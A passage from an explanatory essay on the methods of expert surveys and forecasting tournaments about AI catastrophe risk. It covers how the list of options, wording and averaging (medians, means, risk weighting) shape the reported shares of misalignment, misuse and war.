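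Dividing each figure by the total does not give each risk's share of catastrophes, because a catastrophe that belongs under three headings goes into the total three times. The result also depends on which risks are included. Dangerous capabilities would get 24% of the total for the five risks in the table, but only about 8% of the total for all 24 risks.

Another problem with the imaginary expert is that the average for dangerous capabilities comes from people who claimed to know about that subject, while the average for power centralization comes from a partly different group. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. If so, people who rated all 24 risks might give lower figures for most of them.

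### AI's part of all catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask for a total, though a different one. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts forecasting questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

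| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert put this at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The Institute used each respondent's two answers to calculate AI's share of the total risk. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

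AI's share of the total risk is 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The difference seems to come almost entirely from the AI risk itself, which is five times as high with rapid progress. In that scenario, a total risk of 15% minus an AI risk of 10% leaves 5 percentage points for catastrophes without AI. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. The calculation is rough because medians of different answers don't have to be consistent with each other, but it suggests that experts expect about the same risk from other causes in both scenarios.

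In their written comments, respondents disagreed about what a catastrophe without AI would look like. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share rejected this and considered the main dangers outside AI substantial risks in their own right.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose an expert imagines 100 futures, 15 of which contain a catastrophe. AI is the decisive cause in four of them. In six more, it is one of several things that had to go wrong, as when terrorists use it to speed up work on a pathogen they partly designed by other means. It plays no role in the last five. AI's share of the catastrophes is 27% (4/15) if the expert counts only the first four, and 67% (10/15) if the expert counts all ten. In this example, changing the counting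 rule makes as much difference as going from slow to rapid progress did in the survey.

The Institute's summary contains both readings. It introduces the question as one about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" but reports the answers as forecasts of an "AI-related" catastrophe. The first phrase suggests that AI has to do the damage itself, while the second could cover all ten cases in the example. It could even cover a war in 2080 in which both sides used AI as routinely as armies now use electricity, even if AI made no difference to how the war began or ended. An expert who counted every such case would give a share close to 100%, just as "environment" can explain all cancer if defined broadly enough.

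The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

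These answers are hard to reconcile with the Delphi study. The experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave at most a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031. The Delphi experts gave almost the same probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though the threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The two panels may disagree. But the Delphi experts could also count losses other than deaths or money, such as the collapse of privacy, and they may have included harm that builds up over five years, while LEAP asked about an event. If the panels hold similar views, many of the Delphi study's catastrophes must be of these less tangible kinds, or the 24 risks must overlap a great deal.

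### The tournament of 2022

LEAP's questions about catastrophe follow those of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute held from June to October 2022. Both use the same threshold for a catastrophe. The tournament's 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) worked partly in teams. They wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts.

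The tournament asked about each source of danger separately. The median superforecaster gave a 4% probability to a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% to one caused by AI and 1.8% to a biological one. A nuclear war that starts because an AI system gives a false warning could count under two of these headings, and so could an epidemic from a pathogen that AI helped to design. Dividing the AI figure by the sum of all three gives 27%, but this is AI's share of the combined risk only if forecasters counted every such case under exactly one heading.

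Most participants also answered constant-sum questions about priorities, in which they divided money among the same dangers. When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential catastrophes, superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although they thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one from AI. They may have felt that work on AI was underfunded, or been thinking of extinction, which they thought AI was about ten times as likely to cause as nuclear weapons.

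As in LEAP, the answers depended on how far AI advances. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below their own estimates. They attribute the gap partly to the threshold for a catastrophe, which was around 800 million deaths in the tournaments and one million in their study. They also point out that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who had no record of accurate forecasting, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

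### Choosing the main causes

The Delphi study also included a simpler question, in which all 272 experts picked from the whole list up to three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Each percentage is the share of experts who picked that risk as one of their top three, not a probability like those in the earlier table. The percentages would add up to 300% if everyone picked three risks. A risk that all 272 experts ranked fourth would get 0%, however dangerous they thought it was. The ranking by picks also differs in places from the ranking by severity. Competition is among the five most severe risks but not the five most often picked. Overreliance on AI was eighth by picks and twentieth by severity, perhaps because many of the experts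 who picked it had not rated it.

On 6 November 2026, Kauk sent the same prompt to 241 large language models from 33 developers, five times at each setting for how long a model reasons. In the prompt, Kauk asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and then for the most likely primary cause, allowing only one answer.

The models' median probability was 10%. Loss of control over AI was the primary cause in 88% of the answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failure in 1% and malicious use in about 0%. At their default settings, 221 of the 241 models gave loss of control as the primary cause in most of their runs.

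As with any single-choice question, these figures are shares of answers, not of risk. If every respondent put 40% of the risk on loss of control, 30% on competition, 20% on malicious use and 10% on organisational failure, the result would be 100% for loss of control.

One can work out how little the actual figures reveal. Assume that every answer names the cause with the largest share. With four options, the largest share must be at least 25%, and it can be anything up to 100%. The average share for loss of control is lowest if the 88% who chose it gave it barely 25% and everyone else gave it nothing:

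0.88 × 25% = 22%

It is highest if the 88% gave it everything and the remaining 12% put it a close second, at just under half:

0.88 × 100% + 0.12 × 50% = 94%

So the result is consistent with an average share anywhere between 22% and 94%. For malicious use, which almost no respondent named, the average could be anything from zero to just under 50%, because a cause can be a close second in every answer and never be chosen.

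The low figure for malicious use therefore doesn't contradict the 2020 survey, in which misuse had a mean between 15% and 18%. Most respondents to that survey might also have chosen loss of control if allowed only one cause, because the three misalignment scenarios together made up half of the median respondent's total.

The options overlapped, which made respondents' choices harder to interpret. Kauk's description of malicious use included people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents, and the description of competition included companies and armies that hand control to AI, so both included a loss of control. The prompt also let each respondent decide what makes a cause the most important. Mentioning permanent disempowerment in the question may also have steered respondents toward loss of control, since it is very close to what people mean by losing control of AI.

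Kauk writes that the 241 models' answers "are not independent judgments" and likely reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, as well as the choices developers made in aligning them. In 18% of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The models' estimates also varied far less than those of the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. If the models are largely repeating what people have written about AI risk, their agreement can't confirm what the human surveys found, because it may come partly from those surveys.

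## How the list of options moves the answers

A survey's designers decide which scenarios to name, how finely to divide them and what to leave under "other". These decisions can change the probabilities experts give, even if the experts' beliefs stay the same. Psychologists call this effect partition dependence and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with questions about everyday subjects.

### A car that won't start

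In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each type of cause. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how often each branch was the cause, and on average they attributed 8% of failures to the seventh.

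Other participants saw a shorter tree, with three of the six named branches removed. Leaving ignition faults out of a diagram doesn't make them rarer, so the share people gave the removed branches in the full tree should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it didn't.

| Who answered | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 47% | 14% |
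| Students, second short tree | 61% | 23% |
| Professional mechanics | 44% | 22% |

The missing probability went to the causes still on the list. In the first short tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics did better than the students but still gave "all other problems" only half of what it should have received, even though they almost certainly knew about ignition faults. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a problem's branch in two made the problem seem more important, while adding more detail to the branches made little difference.

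People may forget what the list leaves out, but they may also stretch the remaining labels to cover it, as Hirt and Castellan argued in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988). Someone who sees no branch for the starting system might count a bad starter motor as a battery problem. Similarly, a respondent to the 2020 survey who found no option for structural risk could have stretched Part 1 of "What failure looks like" to cover it.

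The list of options also affects doctors' probability estimates. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to two groups of hospital doctors. One group saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. The other group's list included three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered exactly the same diseases as the first group's "none of the above".

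### The whole and its parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994) turned such findings into a general account in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true, and not its alternative B, is then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

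where s stands for support. Naming the parts of an event brings to mind possibilities that people might otherwise overlook, so the parts together usually have more support than the whole. Suppose "misalignment" has a support of 4 and everything else has 6, which makes misalignment 40% likely. If a survey describes it as three separate scenarios with supports of 2, 2 and 1.5, the total becomes 5.5 and the probability rises to 5.5/11.5, or 48%.

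In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. Their average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%. When the question split natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three estimates added up to 73%, and when it split them into seven parts, the total was 127%. The correct figure was about 92%. Three parts gave a more accurate total than one, but seven gave a total that was far too high, so neither a short list nor a long one is always more accurate.

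Naming examples of an event can also lower the probability people give it. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) asked for a single probability but varied the examples in the description, in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" was less likely than death from disease, though the two descriptions mean the same. The unusual examples seem to draw attention away from common ones such as heart disease. Typical examples didn't raise the judgment much, which is a problem for support theory in its original form.

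Both the number of options in a survey and the examples given in each option affect the answers. A misuse option that mentions only a doomsday cult might get a lower estimate than one labeled only "misuse", which lets respondents think of whatever worries them most.

### The pull towards an even split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offered a different explanation. They suggested that people start by giving every option on the list the same probability and then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. A simple version of the idea is

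stated probability = w × (100% / number of options) + (1 − w) × belief

where w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (a completely even split). Take a respondent who believes a scenario has a 4% chance and whose w is 0.25. On a list of six options the respondent will say about 7%, and on a list of three about 11%.

Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found the pull both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people, showed it. Fox and Clemen argued that forgotten causes and ambiguous labels could not fully explain their results. Clearer definitions and a reminder about missing scenarios therefore wouldn't remove a pull that comes from the number of options.

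Financial incentives don't seem to remove the effect either. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, ran betting markets on basketball and World Cup results. When they split an outcome into separate bets, its price, which serves as the market's estimate of its probability, went up. The distortion persisted even though traders who noticed it could have profited from it.

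The list of options seems likely to have a strong effect on answers about AI catastrophe, because nobody has seen one and the 2020 respondents were unsure of their answers. But those respondents had also thought about these scenarios far more than most people, which should have weakened the effect.

### The flat averages of 2020

In the 2020 survey, the mean answers for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an even split over the six options would give. We can't tell from these means alone whether the respondents had no idea and spread their probability evenly.

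Part of the match is arithmetic, since six mean values that add up to 100% must average 16.7%. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why the five named scenarios came out so close to one another.

The individual answers rule out the simplest explanation, that respondents divided the total evenly among the scenarios. An even split would have given every scenario more than 10%, but Clarke and colleagues reported that 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so at most about three of the 75 can have split the total evenly.

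When 75 people disagree in all directions, their averages for the options can end up close together even if the list itself didn't influence anyone's answers. The organisers' example is six imaginary camps, each certain of a different option.

A weaker pull is still possible, because a person's answers can be uneven but still closer to even than their beliefs. Under the formula, a respondent with a pull of w gives every option at least w × 16.7%, even one they consider impossible. Just over half of the respondents put two or more scenarios at 5% or below, so their w was at most roughly 0.3. A pull of that size is far from answering by default, but it could still move a share by several points.

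The organisers' preference for prominent scenarios may also have brought the scenarios' average probabilities closer together, because people rarely keep discussing a scenario that almost everyone finds far-fetched. Respondents could reasonably have taken a scenario's inclusion as a hint that it deserved some probability.

### Three options against one

Even a modest pull matters when one kind of risk has more options than another. In the 2020 survey, misalignment had three scenarios while misuse and war had one each. A respondent might believe that misalignment accounts for 40% of the risk and misuse, war and other scenarios for 20% each. With a pull of 0.3, that respondent's answers would depend on the list as follows.

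| The list | Misalignment, total | Misuse, total |
|---|---|---|
| Three misalignment scenarios and one each for misuse, war and other | 43% | 19% |
| One option for each of the four | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Three misuse scenarios and one each for misalignment, war and other | 33% | 29% |

Misalignment leads misuse by 24 points under the first list and by only four under the last. A survey could easily use the third list, with separate options for terrorists with a pathogen, a dictator who crushes all dissent and a company that seizes power. Someone who worries mainly about misuse might find that division natural.

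In 2020, the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%, the same as an even split across all six options would give them. This may well be a coincidence, since the individual answers were so uneven. But because the two figures match, the total can't show that respondents rated misalignment higher than the list alone would have led them to. To test the list's effect, the organisers would have had to give a random half of the respondents a list with a single misalignment option.

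### The large catch-all

In the fault-tree experiments, people gave the catch-all option too little probability. The 2020 survey doesn't fit this pattern, because respondents gave "other scenarios" a mean of 25%, more than any named scenario and well above an even split.

One interpretation is that the list left out a lot. If the researchers, like most people, tend to neglect whatever a list leaves out, they would have given the missing scenarios an even larger share had the organisers named them. The mechanics gave the catch-all half of what it should have received, and at the same rate the researchers' 25% would become 50%. A figure from cars can't be reliably applied to AI, but it indicates how large the gap could be.

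The researchers may also have differed from the mechanics, since their job is partly to look for dangers that others have missed, and some had already thought of scenarios that hadn't been written up publicly. Others may have used the option for cases that fitted two descriptions badly, or to express a reasonable general doubt that anyone can list the ways the world might end, rather than a belief in any particular scenario.

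"Other" combines many scenarios, each of which might have a smaller share than any of the five listed, so reading it as the leading scenario would be a mistake.

### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

The clearest sign that wording affects estimates of AI risk comes from a different series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, replied.

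The survey had three versions of a separate-probability question about existential catastrophe, and each respondent saw one, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome but named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. AI Impacts had used the first two in a smaller survey in 2022.

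| Version | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years, the median answer to the question about catastrophes from a loss of control was twice as high as the median answer to the general question about AI catastrophes. It should have been lower, because the general question also covers misuse and war.

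In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the first result "weirdly more" and suggested that it arose because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The 2023 figures support the second point. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of those asked about AI advances gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about control. Because people tend to give round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The means are a better guide to the size of the effect, and in 2023 the mean was about a fifth higher for the control question than for the question about AI advances.

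AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that the cause was either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A machine that escapes human control matches many people's picture of an AI catastrophe better than "advances" do.

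Noise alone became a less convincing explanation in 2023, when the larger sample gave the same result. The two means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2 by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. It would produce a gap as large as the one in 2022 about 8% of the time.

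Support theory can accommodate the result too. It requires the parts together to have at least as much support as the whole, but it allows a single vivid part to have more support than the whole. Respondents may also have read the questions differently than intended. Someone who blames extinction on human failure, for example, might not count it as caused by "AI advances". For that respondent, the supposedly narrower question wouldn't be narrower, so a higher answer to it wouldn't be a mistake.

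With the 100-year limit added, the mean fell slightly, as it should when a question covers less. A deadline narrows a question without suggesting how the catastrophe would happen, which may be why it didn't raise the answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". His complaint about clarity is fair, but the only version of the question that came close to specifying a mechanism produced the highest estimates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential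 risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which appeared after a journal published the 2023 results in October 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are therefore the latest available for comparing the versions.

### Other signs in the same survey

Respondents also answered a constant-sum question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the worst outcome got a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the separate question about AI advances. One would expect the constant-sum figure to be higher, because that question assumes such AI exists, and its worst outcome is at least as broad as the one in the separate question.

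If respondents lean towards an even split among the possible outcomes, that would help to explain the gap between the two means. An even split is 50% for a question about a single probability, which has two possible outcomes, and 20% for a question with five. But in 2022 the two means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

In the 2022 answers to the same question, as in the 2020 survey, the averages were far more even than individual respondents' answers. AI Impacts reports means of 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, fairly close to an even 20% each. Yet a quarter of the respondents gave the worst outcome 0%, while almost half gave it at least 10%.

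The list of jobs that respondents considered first may have affected their forecasts as well. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every *occupation*, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant, though Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects like these as a limitation of expert surveys.

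The most extreme case comes from a study of college graduates by the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament. The graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million when the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000). AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. It expects that a researcher who really meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

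### Asking without a list

A survey can avoid any effect of a list by asking an open question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers that asked about harms both with a list and without one. The harms researchers ticked most often on the list were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Asked to write down the one thing that worried them most, they most often named malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), and misinformation (8.8%). Privacy, the category closest to the use of data without consent, got only 4%.

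Only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the median of 5% in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news. But the low figure shows how rarely researchers raise the subject unprompted. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey on these grounds, saying that its framing left no room for other ideas of what the risks are.

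A blank line at the end of a list is a poor substitute for an open question. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and they could add one of their own. Only 115 did, although three-quarters of those considered their addition a substantial or extreme concern. In the 2020 survey, "other scenarios" was already a listed option, so respondents only had to give it a number, and it got the highest average.

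The results also depend on how researchers sort the written answers. O'Donovan and colleagues used 51 categories and counted malicious use separately from misuse. Combined, the two could have totaled as much as 20.5%, more than twice the figure for misinformation. The team also counted "alignment and control", at 4%, separately from existential risk, though some respondents who wrote about losing control of AI may have had human extinction in mind.

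## From individual answers to a group figure

The organisers have to combine dozens of sets of numbers into one. They can report medians or means, add scenarios together before or after averaging, and count every expert equally or give more weight to those who see more risk. These choices can change the published split by tens of percentage points.

### Why medians don't add up

Suppose three experts divide 100% among the 2020 survey's three misalignment scenarios and everything else.

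| | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 | Part 1 | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Expert B | 5% | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| Expert C | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

Each expert's answers total 100%, and so do the means, but the medians total only 65%. A median is the middle answer, regardless of how far the others are from it, so the 40% that each expert gives one scenario has no effect on that scenario's median.

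Each of the three experts put a total of 50% on the three misalignment scenarios, yet the medians for those scenarios add up to 15%. Scaling all four medians so that they total 100% raises this to only 23%. To find the median expert's view of misalignment, the organisers have to add up each expert's three misalignment answers first and then take the median of the sums.

The same thing happened in 2020. The medians for the six scenarios total between 70% and 82.5%. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios total at most 37.5%, although the median respondent's own total for those three was 50%. Many respondents probably thought one of the three was the most likely and gave the other two little probability.

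A sum of medians can easily be misread as a share of the total. Martin reports that war, misuse and "other scenarios" covered around 40% of the probability, "going by medians", but the misalignment medians don't come close to the remaining 60%.

Medians can also total more than 100%. If one expert splits the risk evenly between misalignment and misuse, another between misalignment and war, and a third between misuse and war, all three medians are 50%.

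### When means add up

The mean answers add up to 100% unless some people skip questions or give answers that don't add up to 100%. Suppose one respondent gives misalignment 40%, misuse 40% and war 20%, while another gives misalignment 60% and misuse 40% but skips war. Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the means are 50%, 40% and 20%, a total of 110%, because the mean for war includes only the first respondent.

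The 2020 organisers let respondents skip scenarios, and at least one of the 75 seems to have done so, because at least one scenario had a median of 12.5%. If everyone had answered, the median would have been the 38th answer in order of size, and few people would choose 12.5%. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke recommends offering a list of options rather than letting people type in a probability, because people reason poorly about very small probabilities. The survey's list for total risk went straight from 10% to 15%. If the scenario questions used the same list, a median of 12.5% means that the middle two answers were 10% and 15%, so an even number of people answered and at least one of the 75 skipped that scenario.

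It's less clear whether the organisers also required the answers to add up to a fixed total. According to a newsletter summary posted under Clarke and colleagues' results, the organisers asked people to "allocate probabilities" across the scenarios. That sounds like dividing a fixed amount, but it could equally describe giving six separate answers.

### Two breakdowns of one survey

Clarke and colleagues published only a range for the means of the five named scenarios. A later breakdown gives more exact figures from their unpublished paper: 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for Part 2 and 18% for Part 1. The two versions differ on war and misuse.

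| | Implied by the published means | Later breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Three misalignment scenarios | 45% to 54% | 49% |
| War and misuse together | 30% to 36% | 26% |
| "Other scenarios" | 25% | 25% |
| Total | 100% to 115% | 100% |

The later breakdown describes its figures as means, so it uses the same statistic as the published summary. Adding medians wouldn't give 26% either, since the medians for war and misuse total between 20% and 25%. The likeliest explanation is that somebody worked out the 26% by subtraction:

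100% − 49% − 25% = 26%

This works only if the six means total 100%, and they apparently don't. Misalignment (49%), "other scenarios" (25%), and war and misuse (at least 30% together) add up to at least 104%. Rounding could explain at most two points of the excess, half a point for each of the four figures (war and misuse count separately). The rest must come from skipped questions, answers that didn't have to total 100%, or both.

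Rounding probably explains why 16%, 16% and 18% add up to 50% and not 49%. Unrounded means of 15.6%, 15.7% and 17.7%, for example, would round to those figures but total 49%. According to the breakdown, the difference comes from adding up each person's answers before taking the mean, but the order doesn't affect the result when everyone has answered every question.

War, misuse and "other scenarios" together account for about 40% of the risk by Martin's medians, 51% by the later breakdown, and at least 55% by the published means. All three figures describe the views of the same 75 people in August 2020, though a reader who found them in different places might think expert opinion had shifted.

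### Weighting experts by the risk they see

A mean share counts every expert equally, even when they disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and what would cause it.

| | Total risk | Misalignment's share | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Second expert | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 25.5% | 50% | 20.1% |

The mean share is 50%. But misalignment makes up 20.1 of the 25.5 points of averaged risk, which is about 79%.

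Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The 50% tells us how experts divide up the risk on average, with each person's opinion counting once. The 79% tells us how likely it is that misalignment was the cause if a catastrophe happens, assuming that the two experts were equally likely to be right beforehand. A catastrophe would itself be evidence for the first expert, who thought it 50 times as likely as the second did. The first expert's view of the causes therefore gets 50 times the weight:

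(50 × 80% + 1 × 20%) / 51 ≈ 79%

Mixing the two methods is a mistake. Multiplying the mean total by the mean share gives 25.5% × 50%, or about 13%, well below the 20.1% average of the experts' own estimates.

The published means from 2020 give every respondent equal weight. Weighting respondents by their estimates of the total risk could have changed the means a great deal, because those estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. The most worried respondent would have counted a thousand times as much as the least worried. The mean estimate was 23% and the median 10%, so the less worried half would have had at most about 22% of the weight (half of 10, divided by 23). The weighted split would therefore have depended mainly on how the more worried half divided the risk. The organisers had asked for both the total risk and the split, so they could have calculated the weighted version, but their summary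 doesn't include it.

Weighting by risk also has a drawback. If the respondent who answered 100% was simply overconfident, that error would affect every share. Equal weighting, however, gives full weight to respondents who consider catastrophe almost impossible and may never have thought hard about what would cause one. Publishing both versions would take little extra work.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. It is less sensitive to a few high answers. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while the ordinary mean is about 5%. But it doesn't work well for shares, because the results may not add up to 100%. In a thought experiment published with *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, a fair coin determines which of two biased coins to flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%. The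 chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, which is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean gives about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, for a total of about 20%.

Scaling the results up so they total 100% would fix this case, but a single answer of 0% causes a worse problem. If 74 researchers gave a scenario 50% and one gave it 0%, its geometric mean would be 0%, even after scaling.

### Dividing one median by another

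A similar problem comes up when readers calculate shares from published medians. Suppose three forecasters each estimate the risk of a catastrophe from any cause and the risk of one caused by AI.

| | Any cause | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Median | 10% | 6% | 25% |

The median forecaster attributes 25% of the total risk to AI. A reader who has only the median AI risk, 6%, and the median total risk, 10%, might divide them and get 60%. But the 6% is C's estimate and the 10% is B's, so the result combines estimates from two forecasters who disagree. Dividing the mean AI risk by the mean total risk gives 36%, which weights each forecaster by the total risk they estimate.

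The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 67% is the median of individual shares. Dividing the two published medians (10% by 15%) also gives 67% here, but the two methods can give different answers.

### Who was asked

Any average also depends on who is in the group. In 2020, policy people leaned towards war and misuse and technical people towards misalignment, by roughly five points. Suppose technical researchers give war 10% on average and policy researchers give it 15%. A group with three technical researchers for every policy researcher would average 11.25%, and a group with the opposite mix would average 13.75%. A survey could therefore report a rise of 2.5 points in the risk from war only because its organisers had invited a different mix of people.

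This is a small effect compared with the disagreement among individuals, so knowing someone's field would have told you only a little about how they divided the risk. For every scenario, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers was at least 15 points, three times the difference between the fields.

Researchers who lean toward the danger their field deals with may have chosen the field because they already feared that danger most, or they may have come to fear it by thinking about it every day. The survey can't separate these explanations because it asked everyone only once. Even if policy researchers know more about war, their shares aren't necessarily more accurate, because giving war a share also requires judging how likely misalignment is, and technical researchers may know more about that.

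Fields can differ more in how much risk they see overall. Astral Codex Ten describes surveys by Müller and Bostrom, from 2012 to 2014, of 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. If a survey of such a group weighted each respondent's shares by their estimate of total risk, a philosopher would count almost three times as much as a technical researcher.

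### Agreement or separate camps

Two panels can both average 50% for misalignment and 50% for misuse while their members answer differently. On one panel, everyone answers 50% and 50%. On the other, half the experts answer 90% and 10%, and the other half answer 10% and 90%. The first panel agrees that both dangers are serious. Everyone on the second thinks one of them is fairly minor, but they disagree about which, and none of them believes the published split.

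The two panels have the same average, but readers should treat them very differently. If half the experts on the second panel are badly wrong, it would be very useful to find out which half, and a good argument could change the average substantially. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find the sources of such divisions, measuring how convincing they found different accounts of how AI could become dangerous. Unlike a 50% average, such answers give readers something to argue about.

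The 2020 respondents were clearly nearer to the second panel than to the first, since most of them gave several scenarios 10% or less. It's harder to say whether they formed distinct camps. The weak correlations between answers for different scenarios might seem to rule camps out, but they don't. In the organisers' example of six completely polarised camps, the correlation between any two options would be

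−(1/6) / (5/6) = −0.2

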